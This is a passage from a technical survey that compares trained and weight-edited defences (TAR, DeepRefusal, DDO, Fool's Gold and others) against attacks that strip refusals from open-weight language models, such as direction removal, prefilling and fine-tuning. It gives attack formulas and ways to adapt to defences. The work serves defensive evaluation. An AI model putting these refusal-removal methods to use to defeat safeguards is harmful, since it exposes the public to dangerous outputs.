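Prefilling alone never raised a rate by more than nine percentage points on the 8-billion-weight models, but it had a larger effect on smaller ones. On a 3-billion-weight Llama model with SEAM, prefilling succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests, direction removal on 41%, and the two together on 80%. On a small Qwen model, SEAM resisted direction removal better than TAR did but resisted prefilling less well. Direction removal succeeded on 16% of requests against SEAM and 26% against TAR, while prefilling succeeded on 34% against SEAM and 2% against TAR.

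Combining attacks doesn't always help the attacker. Adding prefilling to direction removal lowered the attack success rate against TAR on AdvBench from 62% to 43%. A tester who ran only the combined attack would have overestimated TAR's safety.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a trained measure meant to resist direction removal. During training, the algorithm removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, at the layer where this most increases the likelihood of harmful answers. It then calculates the gradient that makes those answers less likely in the edited copy and applies it to the original weights. TAR does much the same, but it fine-tunes the copies instead of removing a direction from them.

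The comparison of trained and weight-edited safety measures used Llama-3.1-8B, with fine-tuning as a second attack. The last column gives the higher of the two attacks' success rates, since an attacker with the weights can choose either.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning (%) | Direction removal (%) | Higher rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 76.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
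| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

TAR does 26 points better than ART under fine-tuning and 18 points worse under direction removal. Each measure mainly resists the attack its developers simulated, and ART gives no protection against fine-tuning. The model with both measures has the lowest worst-case attack success rate, but the attacker still succeeds on two requests in three.

The 83% for TAR also casts doubt on the earlier 26%. Both figures are for direction removal on BeaverTails, but the experiments used different judges and different BeaverTails requests. The untouched model's rate also rose, from 85% to 99%. TAR's large advantage in the first experiment may therefore owe a lot to how that experiment scored answers.

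ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On Gemma-3-1B, it lowered the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

### Training refusals that are harder to remove

Direction removal works well when most of a model's refusal behaviour depends on one direction. Several trained measures are meant to reduce that dependence, either by varying the refusals in the training data or by removing the direction while the model is being trained to refuse.

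Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), the group behind ROSI, took the first approach in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace that is easy to find. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests with longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Each refusal described the topic neutrally, declined the request and gave an ethical reason.

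| Model | Refusals, original model (%) | Refusals, extended-refusal model (%) | MMLU, extended-refusal model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The arrows show the change caused by direction removal. All three extended-refusal models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but two of them also became less capable, losing about five points on MMLU. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that training had tied refusal more closely to the model's other functions.

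The comparison is between the original chat models and models with extra safety training, so either the longer refusals or the extra training could have made the difference. An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that extra training alone isn't enough. On Llama-3-8B, further training on ordinary refusals lowered the success rate of direction removal only from 92.5% to 83.5%.

There is a possible explanation in how refusals begin. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, worked out how the first word of a refusal affects training. Each word $k$ in the model's vocabulary has a vector $w_k$, and the model gives it probability $p_k$. If the training example begins with word $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activations is

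$$g = \sum_k p_k\,w_k - w_r$$

When every refusal begins with "I", the same vector $w_r$ appears in every gradient, so training keeps pushing the model in much the same direction. Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, roughly the number of directions the gradients are spread across. For the first words, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if all refusals begin with the same word and 4 if they are split evenly among four words.

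To test the idea, Labunets trained versions of a 1-billion-weight model, OLMo-2, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different refusal openings. He compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of requests, so their refusal rates were similar before the attack. The more varied the openings, the less direction removal reduced refusal. This is a small experiment on one model, and the attacker removed only one direction. Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. Extended refusals also have varied openings, because they begin with a description of the topic, and this may partly explain why they work.

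DeepRefusal, the measure developed by Xie and colleagues, takes the second approach. As in ReFAT, the model practises refusing while the refusal direction $r$ is missing from its activations $h$. DeepRefusal adds randomness:

$$h' = h - q\,m\,(r \cdot h)\,r$$

The switch $q$ is drawn separately for each layer, and $m$ for each layer and word position. Each equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so removal happens in a fraction $p^2$ of cases. The training data also includes harmful requests followed by the start of a compliant answer, which prepares the model for prefilling.

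With $p$ at 0.5, direction removal succeeded on 0.2% of requests against the protected Llama-3-8B and 0.0% against the protected Gemma-7B, compared with 92.5% and 78.9% against the original models. It still succeeded on 36.9% of requests against the protected Llama-2-7B. Prefilling succeeded on at most 0.4% of requests against any of the four protected models, compared with 86.8% against the original Llama-3-8B.

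The protection appears abruptly as $p$ increases. In a separate series on Llama-3-8B, direction removal succeeded on 73.5% of requests at $p = 0.3$, 3.3% at 0.5 and none at 0.7. Over the same range, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 23.5% to 28.5% and then 40.5%. If matching DeepRefusal to another measure by over-refusal meant lowering $p$ to 0.3, DeepRefusal would lose almost all of its protection. A tester should therefore report results at several values of $p$.

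### Editing the model to mislead the attacker

Edited measures for this attack try to spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. Truong's refusal aliases rename the signal. Wherever a matrix would write along the refusal direction $r$, the edit makes it write along a short random vector $v$ instead:

$$W' = W + (v - r)\,r^{\top} W$$

If $r$ is (1, 0) and $v$ is (0, 0.02), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4.06). A second edit adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. The aim is for the model to keep refusing while the attacker finds little difference between harmful and harmless requests.

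The evidence for aliases is weak. Truong measured a refusal score, which is higher when the model retains more refusal, rather than the share of harmful requests answered after the attack. On Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without aliases and from 10.2 to 7.8 with them. The unprotected model's score stayed clearly positive, so the attack seems to have worked poorly even without aliases. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues had almost eliminated refusal from a model of the same name. Truong's conference version, *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, reports the same gain of 2.16 points but names the model as Llama-3.1-8B, so anyone repeating the test would first need to establish which model was used.

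The attack worked on Gemma-2-9B, lowering the unprotected model's score from 7.1 to −16.0. The score fell only to −1.3 with aliases, while representation rerouting gave no benefit. However, the aliases also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. Rerouting left accuracy unchanged, so the two protected models were poorly matched.

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) has much better evidence behind it. In the terms of the earlier formula, it raises $b$. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, called neurons, that read from the residual stream and write back to it. DDO takes over a few neurons that contribute little. Each one reads the strength $a$ of the refusal signal and writes a decoy along a direction $u$ at right angles to refusal:

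$$\text{decoy} = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

The constants $s$ and $\beta$ set the decoy's strength, and $\sigma$ again maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1. With both constants at 1, a refusal signal of 2 produces a decoy of length 3.5, a signal of 4 produces one of 15.7, and a signal of −2 produces one of 0.5. Harmful requests therefore trigger large decoys, while harmless ones mostly don't. If decoys raise $b$ from 1 to 30 while $a$ stays at 3, the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction falls to 0.1. Removing the estimated direction then leaves 99% of the refusal signal in place.

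DDO is a hybrid of training and editing. Muhamed and colleagues call it a weight edit because it leaves the other weights frozen and compiles the decoys into the released file, but it chooses the decoy directions by gradient descent, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and a loss that rewards refusals. This optimisation also provides most of the protection. Direction removal succeeded on 85.1% of requests against Llama-3-8B with no defence, 72.3% with random decoys, and 1.8% with optimised decoys.

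They also ran several attacks on six trained measures for the same model. The table shows four of these measures, including RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations during training. The prompt attack uses a second language model to keep revising the request. The weight search automatically tries many edits and keeps the one that succeeds most often.

| Llama-3-8B | Harmless but alarming requests answered (%) | Prompt attack success (%) | Direction removal success (%) | Weight search success (%) |
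|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 94.8 | 55.1 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 95.6 | 32.1 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.8 | 34.6 | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| ReFAT | 60.4 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 85.3 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 38.8 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| DDO | 91.6 | 37.5 | 1.8 | 18.0 |

All five protected models appear highly resistant to standard direction removal, but they differ widely under the weight search. The search restored harmful answers from ReFAT and latent adversarial training almost as often as from the untouched model. It nearly always failed against RepBend, and DDO was the second most resistant. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, while an edit is easier to locate. This could explain why RepBend outperformed DDO, but ReFAT is also trained and did far worse than DDO.

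The ranking under prompt attack is quite different. ReFAT did best and RepBend worst among the protected models, though ReFAT's caution with harmless requests may account for its lead. RepBend's 1.3% also understates its failure rate against someone who holds the weights, because that attacker can still send prompts and so succeeds on at least 38.8% of requests.

Results from Xie and colleagues are a further reason to distrust the column for standard removal. They tested direction removal against latent adversarial training on the same Llama model, and it succeeded on 91.0% of requests, compared with 6.8% in the table. The two groups chose directions and judged answers differently, and may have used different versions of the protected model. But the weight search succeeded on 82.3% of requests, which is much closer to 91.0%, so the 6.8% may reflect a weak attack.

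An attacker can adapt to DDO by removing a direction, estimating a new one on the altered model, and repeating. Over several rounds, this attack succeeded on up to 65% of requests against DDO, compared with 58% for RepBend, 60% for ReFAT and 75% for rerouting. The attack also damaged the models' conversational quality, which was scored out of 10. RepBend fell from 7.7 before the attack to 6.2 after the last round, ReFAT fell from 7.4 to 4.0, and DDO ended at 5.8.

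The 65% comes from a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, while the figures in the table come from a version with a single decoy neuron per layer. More groups make repeated removal harder but weaken the defence against a single removal, because the same total strength is spread over more decoys. In one test, going from one group to four raised the success rate of a single removal from 10% to 27%. A developer can release only one version, so quoting the best figure from each would overstate the protection that the released model provides.

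DDO carried over well to other models. Across six families, standard removal succeeded on 66.5% to 90.7% of requests against untouched models and on at most 8.0% against models with DDO. The trained measures were less consistent. Against rerouted models, removal succeeded on 65.0% of requests for Gemma-2-9B and 77.6% for Qwen3-8B. It succeeded on 0% for Yi-1.5-9B, but that rerouted model answered 50.3% of harmful requests without any attack, compared with 27.0% for the untouched model.

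Unequal tuning probably explains some of DDO's advantage on these other families. Muhamed and colleagues made 30 trial runs for DDO on each model but tried three to five configurations of each trained measure. Including tuning also reduces DDO's speed advantage. One run of DDO takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, against 1 to 15 hours for the trained measures, which gives their figure of 30 to 450 times faster. If all 30 trials took two minutes each, tuning DDO would take an hour, against 3 to 75 hours for three to five runs of a trained measure, so DDO would be about 3 to 75 times faster.

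The attacks also did not include fine-tuning, which DDO's threat model excludes. ART's results show that resistance to direction removal does not necessarily protect against fine-tuning. A developer who wants to publish weights would need to test DDO against fine-tuning before choosing it over TAR.

### Making the attacker's answers unreliable

Fool's Gold, a trained measure, trains the model to behave normally as released but to give fluent answers with a critical error once someone has removed the refusal direction. An attacker can still remove refusal, but the resulting answers are meant to be useless. As in ART, training simulates the attack, but here it rewards wrong answers from the attacked copy. Separate loss terms keep the released model's refusals and ordinary answers close to what they were.

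Russinovich first tested whether a model can learn such a conditional behaviour by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to produce a harmless marker phrase. After training under simulated removal, the model produced the marker in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% after it. A model trained without the simulation produced it in 78.31% of answers before the attack and 0.14% after. The behaviour therefore depends on simulating the attack during training, not just on the wording of the examples.

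He then trained eight models to give faulty answers to questions about chemical and biological hazards, and seven passed the criteria he had set in advance. After direction removal, 51% to 90% of their answers contained an error that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for unprotected models under attack. The comparison matters because attacked models make such errors even without the defence. On GPT-OSS-20B, 45% of answers had a fatal error without it and 73% with it.

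An attacker can defeat the measure on some models by sampling many answers and combining their most common details. This recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 test prompts (8.3%) on the protected Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B, though these rates are rough because there were so few prompts. Retraining the protected Qwen3-14B to comply, without rewarding correct answers, removed its refusals but left fatal errors in more than half of its answers.

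Testers can't use an ordinary attack success rate to compare Fool's Gold with TAR or DDO, because a judge that only checks whether an answer looks harmful would count most of Fool's Gold's wrong answers as successful attacks. For all three measures, the judge would have to check whether the answers are correct, which requires more expertise and more care with dangerous material. Testers would also need to consider the harm a wrong answer could do if someone followed it. Russinovich says safe deployment would need closer control over the false content than he demonstrated.

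Other testers could adopt a rule from his protocol. Before he assessed the defence, each attack had to reduce refusals to at most 20% while leaving the model coherent and willing to give harmful answers. If an attack fell short, he searched for a stronger one and gave the defence no credit. When a measure tries to preserve refusal, as TAR and DDO do, a good defence would also make the attack fall short, so testers can apply the rule only to the untouched copy of the model. An attack that leaves most refusals intact there, as seems to have happened in the test of aliases on Llama, is too weak to show that either kind of measure is robust.

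## Making scores from different attacks comparable

A 20% attack success rate from prompts and a 20% rate from attacks on the weights can describe very different risks. The first might mean that one harmful request in five worked on the first try, while the second might mean that one in five worked on at least one of a hundred edited copies of the model. The answers may also differ in quality, because an attack on the weights can damage the model's abilities.

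The two attackers also pay at different times. Someone who sends prompts pays for every try, whereas someone who edits the weights does most of the work once and can then reuse the edited model. Suppose that preparing an attack costs $F$, each try costs $c$, and the attacker makes $k$ tries at each of $R$ requests. If a share $s$ of the requests succeeds, the cost per successful request is

$$\frac{F + kRc}{sR} = \frac{F}{sR} + \frac{kc}{s}$$

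For example, if a prompt attack has no preparation cost, makes eight tries per request at a cost of 1 each, and succeeds on 20% of requests, each success costs 40. A weight attack with the same success rate might cost 2,000 to prepare and then need one try per request, also at a cost of 1. Each success would then cost 105 if the attacker has 100 requests and 6 if they have 10,000.

Che and colleagues' lower-bound argument about prompts applies equally to a limited search over edits. No formula converts the rate for prompts into the rate for edits, but a tester can equalise, or at least report, four choices that affect both: the number of tries, the tuning of the attack, the judge, and how much capability the model must keep.

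### Number of tries

When Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM with direction removal, they counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. They also measured success with fewer versions, chosen at random or by how well they worked on separate validation requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Requests | Measure | 1 random version | 20 random versions | 1 validated version | 5 validated versions | All 96 versions |
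|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 39 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 49 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| | TAR | 13 | 52 | 30 | 47 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 56 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
| | TAR | 30 | 66 | 40 | 56 | 77 |

On BeaverTails, the rate against SEAM is 4% for an attacker who picks a version blindly, 58% for one who first tries the versions on other requests and keeps the best edited model, and 73% for one who keeps all 96 edited models and can recognise a good answer among 96. A fair comparison for the 58% is a prompt attack that also chooses one approach in advance and tries each request once. The 73% should be compared with a prompt attack that gets 96 tries per request.

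The budget also changes which measure looks better. On all three sets of requests, SEAM has the lower attack success rate with one random version, but TAR has the lower rate with all 96.

As with repeated prompts, a tester can't infer the success rate at a large budget from the rate at a small one. If the versions succeeded independently, the single-version rates on BeaverTails would imply that 96 versions succeed on 98% of requests against SEAM and 99% against TAR. They actually succeed on 73% and 26%, so different versions must often succeed on the same requests, especially against TAR. A version chosen in advance can also perform poorly. On HarmBench, the version that did best in validation succeeded on only 8% of requests against SEAM, while the best five together reached 90%.

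The budget table gives 77% for TAR on HarmBench, but the main results of Kuo and colleagues give 33%. The full search can't have reached only 33% if the other figures in that row of the budget table are right, because five random versions already reached 52%, and adding versions can never reduce the number of requests that at least one version answers. A table in the appendix also gives 77%, but it repeats the whole row, so it is probably the same data and not a second measurement.

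Averaging the two figures would be a mistake. It is better to quote both, use 77% for any decision about safety, and check which conclusions depend on the choice. TAR beats SEAM's 93% either way, by 60 points with the lower figure and 16 with the higher one. The effect of the attack itself is much less certain. TAR answered 29% of these requests without any attack, so direction removal added either 4 points or 48.

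### Tuning the attack

Readers can't tell how strong an attack was from its name. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four public tools for direction removal on 16 models because nobody had established their relative effectiveness. Results can also depend on the method of removal. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a newer Gemma model kept 4.7 percentage points more of its refusals than its predecessor after direction removal, but 26.0 points fewer after a different method of removing refusal.

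One remedy is to search for the strongest version of each attack on each model, using the same number of trials each time. Hossain and colleagues did this in TamperBench, their test of 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. The ninth disturbs the model's activations while it runs. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program ran 40 trials with different settings.

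They then discarded every trial that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question, by more than 10% of its starting value. From the remaining trials, they kept the one with the highest harmfulness score. They did not run this search for the activation attack because it takes seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. The lack of tuning may partly explain why the activation attack looked comparatively mild on the larger models.

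The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own judge. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 that depends on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing the answer is. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers scored 1 and the rest were refusals, or that the model always complied but gave mediocre answers, so the average is not an attack success rate.

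No model withstood all nine attacks. Each model's worst average score exceeded 0.68 in the first version of the study and 0.74 in the revised version. Five of the models were Llama-3-8B variants with trained safety measures: ReFAT, representation rerouting, latent adversarial training (LAT), TAR and contrastive representation learning (CRL). CRL trains the model to give harmful prompts similar activations, so that it can't tailor a detailed answer to each prompt.

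After malicious tampering, the unprotected chat model refused 10% of harmful requests. ReFAT, rerouting, LAT and CRL refused between about 9% and 13%, which is not noticeably better, while TAR refused 38%.

CRL lowered the average score across the malicious attacks by 0.25 from the unprotected model's 0.77, but it lowered the worst score by only 0.01 from 0.88. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.21. An attacker who holds the weights can choose the most effective attack, so the worst score is the relevant one for that attacker. The average better reflects how much searching an attacker would need to do.

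The revised study gave several of the attacks a much larger amount of harmful training data. Its average scores were 0.76 for the unprotected model, 0.70 for CRL and 0.41 for TAR, so CRL's advantage over the unprotected model shrank from 0.25 to 0.06. The later averages come from a second judge, so the comparison is inexact, but stronger attacks are a plausible cause of the change. In a separate experiment, adding harmful data raised the best score of one fine-tuning attack from about 0.63 to 0.70. The abstract of the first version described CRL as a leading defence, while the revised abstract concludes that such defences largely fail when the attacker searches over settings.

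TamperBench can't yet rank trained measures against edited ones because it includes neither edited measures nor direction removal. A tester who adds both should search for the best version of direction removal for each model separately, as with adaptive prompts.

### The judge

Two judges can score the same model differently, even when one was trained to imitate the other. Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacked models with a language model that follows StrongREJECT's written criteria and with a smaller model trained to predict those scores. The average scores were 0.84 and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B before chat training, and 0.76 and 0.65 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, but using a different judge for each of two safety measures could by itself produce a gap of more than 0.1.

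Whole safety tests agree less well. Hossain and colleagues compared the change in the StrongREJECT score with the change on three other safety tests across 48 model-attack pairs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 means that both tests rank the pairs identically. The tests use different requests as well as different judges, so the judges account for only part of the disagreement.

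High overall agreement between graders can also hide a large error on one safety measure. Hossain and colleagues marked MMLU-Pro with a program that looks for the letter of the chosen option, and checked it with a language model. The two agreed on 98.4% of answers when TAR was excluded. But the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers, and often wrote out the chosen option instead. The program scored it at 18% and the language model at 24%. A judge of harmful answers could be biased in the same way if one safety measure changes how a model phrases its replies.

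*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* deals with this by reporting three outcomes for the same experiments. The main one is whether a classifier called WildGuard labels the answer a refusal. The other two are whether WildGuard labels the answer harmful and whether HarmBench's classifier does. If two safety measures rank in the same order on all three outcomes, the ranking is less likely to be an artefact of one classifier.

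A tester can also correct for a judge's errors. Let $t$ be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. If the judge reports an attack success rate $o$, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the judge flags 20% of answers as harmful under both a prompt attack and a weight attack, and catches 95% of the answers that are harmful. Under the prompt attack, it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, so the rate corrected for judge errors is 19%. The weight attack produces more fluent nonsense, so the judge wrongly flags 15% of harmless answers, and the corrected rate is 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people need to grade a random sample of answers from each attack separately. Error rates measured on ordinary jailbreaks may not hold for a model with damaged weights.

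Judge errors matter more when an attack counts as successful if any one of many tries succeeds. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 38% chance of flagging at least one of 96 harmless answers. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the effect may be smaller. Still, a tester who reports the best of many tries should check the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

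### Capability left after the attack

Without a limit on lost capability, a search for the most harmful answers can select a model that is useless to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues found that harmfulness scores rose when they raised this limit from 10% to 20%, most sharply for CRL and three Qwen models. With no limit, the highest-scoring attack on ReFAT cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to 0%, and Qwen3-8B lost about 41 points. These models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT, but they are unlikely to give an attacker much practical help.

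A limit based on each model's own starting score can favour a measure that has already damaged the model. In the first version of TamperBench, TAR answered about 22 of 140 MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack (16%), compared with about 62 for the unprotected model (44%). Under the 10% rule, an attack still counted if the unprotected model lost six correct answers, but TAR could lose only two. The search may therefore have discarded some effective attacks on TAR.

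The small number of questions is a problem for the other models too. At 44% accuracy on 140 questions, the standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, almost as large as the permitted drop of 4.4 points, so chance will decide whether some attacks pass. A better rule would use more questions and require the same minimum accuracy from both attacked models, whichever measure protects them. The tester can also report the percentage drop, since it shows how much of its accuracy each model lost in the attack.

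A less capable model can look safer even when no safety measure has been applied. The Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.08 lower on StrongREJECT than the one with 8 billion. The smaller model refused 12% of requests and the larger one 10%, so the lower score mostly reflects worse answers.

Multiple-choice tests also miss some kinds of damage. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, TAR's MMLU score rose from 47.4% to 48.4% after one version of direction removal. But its score on ordinary instructions, which measures how closely answers match the wording of reference answers, fell from 28.9 to 21.6. The same score rose from 31.6 to 34.5 for the model without TAR. Damage to ordinary answers may not deter an attacker, who can use the attacked model only for harmful requests and keep an unmodified one for everything else. Testers should therefore measure ability on tasks close to the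 harmful ones, as well as general ability.

Other side effects don't involve ability. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether removing refusal changes how a model makes decisions under uncertainty. He compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with published versions of each that lacked the refusal direction. All four predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over 18 weeks, making five predictions per stock per week, for 21,600 in total. The original models never refused the task, so differences between the versions can't come from lost refusals in the task.

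The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, their stated confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. All four models followed the required format every time, although the edited Gemma model was less specific about what would change its prediction. None of the models showed any skill at predicting stocks, so an accuracy test would have missed the shift in optimism.

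The study covers one task and two models edited by the same person, so the sizes of these shifts may differ for other tasks and models. But a developer who deletes an unwanted trait from a model's weights uses the same kind of operation, and could change the model's decisions without lowering its benchmark scores. Training could also have this effect. A tester should run the same decision task on both protected models before and after the attack.

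Fafuła also found that the edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the instructions. A chat template is the file that arranges messages into the text a model reads. He discarded those results and reran the edited model with the original template. The same problem could invalidate any of these measurements, so a tester should check that all the models receive exactly the same text before comparing scores.

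### What to report with each score

A short record of these choices lets a reader see whether two scores are comparable. The example below uses SEAM, a trained measure, and ROSI, a weight edit, both tested on Llama-3.1-8B with HarmBench requests. SEAM was tested against direction removal, and ROSI against a fixed list of prompts.

| Item | What to record | SEAM (trained) | ROSI (edited) |
|---|---|---|---|
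| Access | What the attacker can see and change, and whether the original weights are public | Weight access; original weights public | Prompt-only access |
| Tries | Success rate at several budgets, and whether any success counts | 8% with one validated version, 90% with five, 93% with all 96; any success counts | 5.3% with one answer per request |
| Tuning | Number of trials, and the data used to choose among them | 96 versions, ranked on validation requests for the smaller budgets | None; the prompts existed before the edit |
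| Judge | Its name, what it counts as success, and its error rates for this attack | HarmBench's 13-billion-weight classifier, which labels answers harmful or not | An automatic classifier |
| Capability before the attack | Scores of the protected model | 63.0% on MMLU | 67.6% on MMLU |
| Capability after the attack | The same tests on the attacked model, and any minimum required | 61.5% on MMLU after one version of the attack | 67.6% on MMLU, because prompts don't change the weights |

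The 93% and the 5.3% come from attackers with different access, budgets and tuning, so the gap between them doesn't establish that the edited measure is far safer. To make the scores comparable, a tester would have to run direction removal on the ROSI model with the same 96-version search and the same judge, and give both models the same prompt attacks.

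## Calculating whether the ranking survives a change of access

A tester can check whether the better measure depends on the attacker's access by using four comparable failure rates, one for each measure (trained and edited) under each kind of attack (prompts and attacks on the weights). With more than two measures, the tester can rank them at each level of access and calculate how well the rankings agree. If fine-tuning access is a third level, the tester repeats the calculation for each pair of levels.

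### Two measures

The rates in this example are invented.

| | Prompt attacks | Attacks on the weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited measure | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| Trained measure | 12% | 60% | 48 points |
| Edited minus trained | −7 points | +30 points | 37 points |

The edited measure does 7 points better against prompts and 30 points worse against attacks on the weights, so the ranking reverses. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two increases:

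$$(90 - 5) - (60 - 12) = 37 \text{ points}$$

An interaction reverses the ranking only if the gaps between the measures at the two levels of access have opposite signs. If the trained measure had failed in 3% of prompt attacks instead of 12%, the interaction would still be 28 points, but the trained measure would be better at both levels.

The signs also stay the same however the tester expresses the rates, whereas the interaction can change. Suppose that moving from prompts to weights raises one measure's failure rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 80%. The interaction is 30 percentage points if the tester subtracts the rates, but there is none if the tester divides them, because both rates double. Either way, the first measure has the lower failure rate at both access levels.

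A tester also has to know how precise the gaps are. If two measures fail at rates $p$ and $q$, each estimated from $n$ requests, the 95% margin on the gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If each rate in the example comes from 100 requests, the gap is −7 ± 8 points under prompts and 30 ± 11 under attacks on the weights, and the interaction is 37 ± 14. The tester could be confident that access affects the two measures differently, but not that the ranking reverses, because the measures might work equally well under prompts. With 200 requests, the gap under prompts is −7 ± 5, and the tester could be fairly confident of the reversal. The formula treats the samples as independent. If both measures are tested on the same requests, comparing them request by request usually gives a narrower margin.

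Averaging over access levels hides the reversal. The simple averages are 47.5% for the edited measure and 36% for the trained one, so a developer who relied on them for a hosted model with private weights would choose the worse measure.

A weighted average is legitimate when a single product faces both kinds of attacker, the weights are their real shares of the attempts, and a failure does about as much harm at either level. A company might host a model and also license copies to customers, for example. If a share $w$ of attacks comes from people who hold the weights, the measures fail equally often when

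$$5 + 85w = 12 + 48w, \qquad w = \frac{7}{37} \approx 19\%$$

The edited measure fails less often overall at a share of 10% (13.5% against 16.8%), but the trained measure fails less often at 30% (26.4% against 30.5%). The share has to come from evidence about attackers, not from the mix of tests run. An average is also wrong for an attacker who can choose the level of access, since that attacker will use whichever level works better.

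### Eight unlearning methods ranked twice

Che and colleagues published data that allow this kind of check on a larger scale. They applied eight unlearning methods, which are designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, to the chat version of Llama-3-8B. They saved eight checkpoints as each method ran and added another TAR model released by its developers, for a total of 65 models. They attacked every model with five input attacks and six tampering attacks, and measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Guessing scores 0.25, and the original model scored 0.70.

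The eight methods include representation rerouting and TAR, which here target knowledge instead of refusal. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the model's loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text. Random misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations for hazardous text, and RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes those activations towards random noise. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) projects the activations to damage performance on hazardous text.

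The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint from each method after the most effective attack of each kind. Rank 1 is the most robust, and $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks.

| Method | After best input attack | Rank | After best tampering attack | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.27 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 | 36 |
| Rerouting | 0.28 | 2 | 0.66 | 6 | 16 |
| TAR | 0.29 | 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 4 |
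| RepNoise | 0.30 | 4 | 0.65 | 5 | 1 |
| PB&J | 0.32 | 5 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| RMU | 0.34 | 6 | 0.57 | 2 | 16 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 7 | 0.71 | 8 | 1 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.39 | 8 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 20.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ methods, the formula is

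$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 96.5}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.15$$

Correcting for the tie at 0.64 gives a correlation of −0.16. GradDiff and TAR badly damaged the model, reducing its conversational quality score from 0.78 to 0.13 and 0.12, respectively. Without these two methods, the correlation is −0.23.

Eight methods are too few to distinguish either figure from zero. A rough 95% interval for the −0.16 runs from −0.8 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with both a near-complete reversal and fairly good agreement. With this sample size, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

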